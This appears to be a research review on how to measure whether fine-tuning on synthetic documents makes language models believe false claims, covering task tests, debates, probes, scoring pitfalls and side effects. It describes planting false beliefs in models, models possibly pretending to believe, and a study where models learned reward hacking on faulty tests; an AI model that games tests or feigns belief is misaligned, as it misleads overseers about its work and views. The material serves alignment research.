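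| Instruction to doubt | It answers a question about baking after a warning that its fine-tuning included something false. |
| Critique | It looks for errors in a text that recommends 450°F. |
| Debate | It defends its answer over four turns against another model. |
| Longer reasoning | It thinks for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. |
| Probe | Researchers read from its internal state whether it represents the claim as true. |

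The claim never appears in the first three tests. They go beyond secondary questions, which test one-step consequences of the claim, because the model must identify baking temperature as relevant without being told.

In these tests, models given the claim in the prompt and models trained on synthetic documents both used it widely, though less reliably in practical tasks when the claim was egregious. Direct editing mostly failed to make models use the claim. One model trained on the false law that gravity weakens with the cube of distance applied that law when estimating how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

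A model's ordinary knowledge can look like use of the injected claim. One false claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices linked to the Fibonacci sequence, a 2018 discovery credited to an invented researcher. When asked to improve a trading program, the model trained on documents cited her research. The directly edited model also built its answer around Fibonacci price levels, but these are a real and popular trading tool, and it mentioned nothing specific to the false claim. The task also hinted at the claim by saying that traders seem to cluster their orders around certain levels. A good task should avoid such hints, and its answer should depend on a detail that only the injected fact supplies.

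The scoring rules differed between these tests too. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each reply fitted the false version or the true one. For practical tasks, it was instructed to label generic replies ambiguous, and Slocum and colleagues left those replies out of the score. For consequences, a reply with nothing specific to the false version counted as agreeing with the true one. Suppose 30 out of 100 replies rely on the false temperature, 450°F, 5 rely on the true one, 350°F, and 65 involve no temperature at all. The rule for tasks gives a score of 30/35, or 86%, and the rule for consequences gives 30%. A model can therefore score high on practical tasks even if it usually doesn't use the false fact. Evaluators can make this clear by reporting all three counts.

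### Disputing the claim

Prompted models and models trained on synthetic documents responded very differently when the claim was disputed. One test used a system prompt stating that the model had just been fine-tuned on something false and instructing it to answer from common sense. Belief fell only slightly in the models trained on documents but substantially in the prompted models.

For example, to test the Kansas claim, Slocum and colleagues told each model that its own answer about the vote came from another model with false beliefs, and asked what was wrong with the answer. The prompted model replied that voters had defeated the amendment, with 59% against. The model trained on documents made a confused remark about a six-week abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed.

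This persistence could mean that the trained model was pretending. To test this, Slocum and colleagues told an untrained model to pretend that a claim was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when told to scrutinise its reasoning. When a false answer would have caused real harm, it gave up subtle claims and claims about past events more readily than the trained models did. When the training conversations instead told the model that the facts were false but that it must act as if they were true, it stopped endorsing them once that instruction was removed.

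The difference in instructions may explain why the model that was taught the false law of gravity used it in physics problems but rejected it when criticising a text. The model has no reason to doubt the first formula it recalls when solving a physics problem, but when asked to find an error, it looks for the most doubtful statement and can still compare the false law with its older knowledge of gravity. Other egregious claims were also fragile, since neither prompting nor synthetic documents reliably made a model choose them over the truth when it read the true and false descriptions side by side.

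A model can also stand by a claim under challenge without understanding it. In the printed debate over Kansas, the opponent argued mainly that a margin of 52% to 48% was too narrow to have such quick legal effects, and never cited the real result. The trained model praised its opponent's "meticulous analysis" and kept its claim. A person with a well-founded belief might respond this way, as might a program that repeats its trained answer whatever the objection. The prompted model in the same test conceded that its story had problems, although the arguments against it were no better.

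Strong evidence had more effect. When a search tool returned a full description of the true version, the trained models' belief in the false version fell substantially. However, search results supporting the false version swayed the original model about as much. Models seem to follow an authoritative source in the prompt whether or not it is correct, so the drop in belief doesn't show that the trained models had retained the true version.

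Evaluators could therefore present both weak and strong objections. If a model has learned Zihipel's weight well, it should stick to 189 pounds when a user asks "Are you sure?" but reconsider when shown a recent medical record that gives 175. Evaluators should also challenge the model the same way on a fact it learned in pretraining, such as the height of Everest, to see how easily it gives way in general.

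More time to think did not consistently reduce belief in the claims. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, which is designed to reason before answering, on six of them. They asked it to reason for up to 30 steps, to analyse more rigorously, or to think for up to a simulated working day, and they also set exact token budgets. The model changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one example about baking a cake, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common advice, but it still chose 450°F. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current reasoning training gives models little practice in questioning what they already believe.

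### Reading the internal state

A probe can look for signs that a model represents a claim as false even while it argues for it. Slocum and colleagues trained one on Llama's internal states for 200 true and false statements about real things, such as whether an airline is a company or a plant. The probe computes

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the internal state at the last token of a statement, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The researchers then applied the probe to statements about the false claims. A claim counted as believed only if the probe labeled the false version true and the true version false.

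By this standard, prompting and synthetic documents both worked for most claims, but not for the most egregious ones. However, the prompted models gave up many of these claims when challenged. This kind of probe seems to detect what the model treats as true in the current conversation, which may not last.

In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any signal that separates false claims from true ones. They trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic documents about 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and added 20 topics that they had not trained it on. They then tested a probe on each topic after fitting it to the other 59. Including true claims in the synthetic documents made it harder for the probe to succeed just by detecting that a fact came from such documents. The probe still classified most of the false claims as false, but it failed on all the events after the end of the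 training data and on three of the five events before it.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim. To find out what the probe relied on, Slocum and colleagues broke it down into simpler features. Some responded to falsehoods and conspiracy theories, as expected, but others responded to "what if" scenarios or to how normal something seemed. The synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have partly separated surprising facts from unsurprising ones. The model might still believe the surprising facts, just as a person can believe a fact while remembering that it came from a sensational magazine article.

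A failed probe isn't conclusive either, because these probes detect only differences that lie along a single direction and carry over to new topics. An internal signal can differ from what the model will do, as with the traces of forgotten facts that remain in a model's likelihoods.

### Facts that models recall but don't use

Other researchers have had more trouble getting models to act on what they learn from synthetic documents. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, call this one of the biggest difficulties in their work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Their models recalled facts well when asked directly, but reasoned and acted in tasks as if they had never learned them. The post reports few scores, so it doesn't show how large the gap between recall and use was.

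They dropped the marker at the start of each document from Slocum and colleagues' recipe and, in some experiments, the ordinary web pages, because both make the model less likely to raise the fact unprompted. They also used fewer, longer documents, about 9,600 of roughly 2,100 tokens each. With the total amount of text fixed, three passes over a smaller set often worked better than one pass over a larger set. Slocum and colleagues had also found that repeating documents was enough for plausible claims, but worked less well for egregious ones. Belief in a false claim about programmers' comments was 80% with 40,000 different documents and 50% with 2,000 repeated ones.

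Two of the changes affect what a task measures. If the task was to rewrite a program in TypeScript, Højmark and Scheurer wrote documents about how the fact applied to rewriting TypeScript programs. They also tried placing the test prompts in front of the training documents, which raised recall more than anything else but made some models much worse as chat assistants. A good result after either change shows that a model can act on a fact in a setting it has practised, but no longer that it can recognise the fact's relevance somewhere new. Evaluators who use these methods need a second set of tasks that look nothing like the training text.

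The training also did general damage. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b trailed off into meaningless text in 2% to 10% of its replies, and some of the trained models scored lower on general benchmarks.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) reports a similar gap for opinions. Training on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses changed the sentiment of models' answers to directly related questions, but not how the models behaved in tasks. Training on conversations with a political slant did change behaviour in tasks. This suggests that the form of the training text matters, although the two sets of texts also differed in subject.

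### Training models to believe the prompt

The prompted models in Slocum and colleagues' study gave up their claims easily, but a model can learn to hold on to facts in its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts. Before each document, they briefly stated the fact in a marked slot in the prompt. They then tested the model with new facts in the slot. On simple questions, the original model acted on the fact without citing the prompt in 9% of replies. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

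The trained model was also harder to dissuade. In one test, after a user told it twice that it was wrong, it still asserted the false fact in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models trained on documents about one particular fact kept asserting it even more often. Using a larger model did not solve the problem. A version with 27 billion parameters acted on the facts about 90% of the time, but it acted on them without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time.

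Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without naming its source. Scores rose on several tests. But the reward was nearly the same as the measure of belief, so the model may have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the fact any more than before.

For evidence that didn't depend on the model's replies, the researchers used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate states into the words they make more likely. They counted how many of the ten strongest words at each layer meant something like "false" or "wrong". Just after a false fact in the slot, the average count was 0.534 for the original model and 0.013 for the trained one. After a true fact, it was about 0.01 for both.

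This is consistent with the trained model taking the false facts to be true. However, training may have weakened the signal in general, because it also lowered the count for false statements elsewhere in the system prompt, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34. Before reinforcement learning, the count didn't predict which facts the model would keep when challenged.

Training on false facts can make a model more credulous about other things. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. The original model gave "real" an average probability of under 1%. The average was 34% for models trained on documents about a single false fact, and 12% for the model trained to accept facts in its prompt. An evaluator who tested only the trained fact would miss this, but could catch it by adding a few questions about invented things that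 don't appear in the training data.

### What later training can reveal

Jose and Stastny (2026) found in *Shallow Beliefs* that a model can pass most of these tests and still not respond to new training the way the belief would lead us to expect. Their experiment concerned reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this can behave worse in unrelated situations. Training with a prompt that presents the cheating as acceptable can prevent this.

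Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then endorsed this view in direct questions, related tasks, critiques and debates adapted from Slocum and colleagues' tests. Next, they trained it by reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, and it learned to cheat.

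Four training runs with the documents ended with misbehaviour scores of 0.37 to 0.55, while five runs without them ended between 0.25 and 0.36. If the model had fully absorbed the view that such cheating is acceptable, learning to cheat should not have made it behave worse in other ways. Putting the same view in the prompt during training did prevent this wider effect.

Synthetic documents worked better for adding a new association. When they linked reward hacking with particular ethical views, models that later learned to cheat adopted those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a connection more predictably than they can replace an existing one. Their result concerns a value judgement, so it may not apply to a fact such as Zihipel's weight. The result is most relevant to edits that contradict something the model already associates strongly with the subject.

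### Whether to call it belief

Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a model to believe something. Slocum and colleagues draw on Daniel Dennett, who held that a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it reliably predicts what it does. On this view, tasks and challenges are the right kind of evidence, and the model with the false law of gravity has no settled belief, because neither version of the law predicts all its answers. They also cite Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, who require an internal state that is accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used by the model, which makes evidence from inside the model necessary. Paul Churchland, another of their sources, doubted that the everyday idea of belief accurately describes even human minds. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that models have "belief-like behavioral tendencies"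 instead of crisp beliefs, and that the main problem is finding good measures of these tendencies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that synthetic documents don't make this problem easier, because a model may still be playing a role or may act on a claim in only some contexts. Sutradhar and Roger's practical definition of belief avoids part of the dispute, but even they don't claim that a model believes a fact about its own situation, because its behaviour can't show whether it accepts the fact or is just going along with it.
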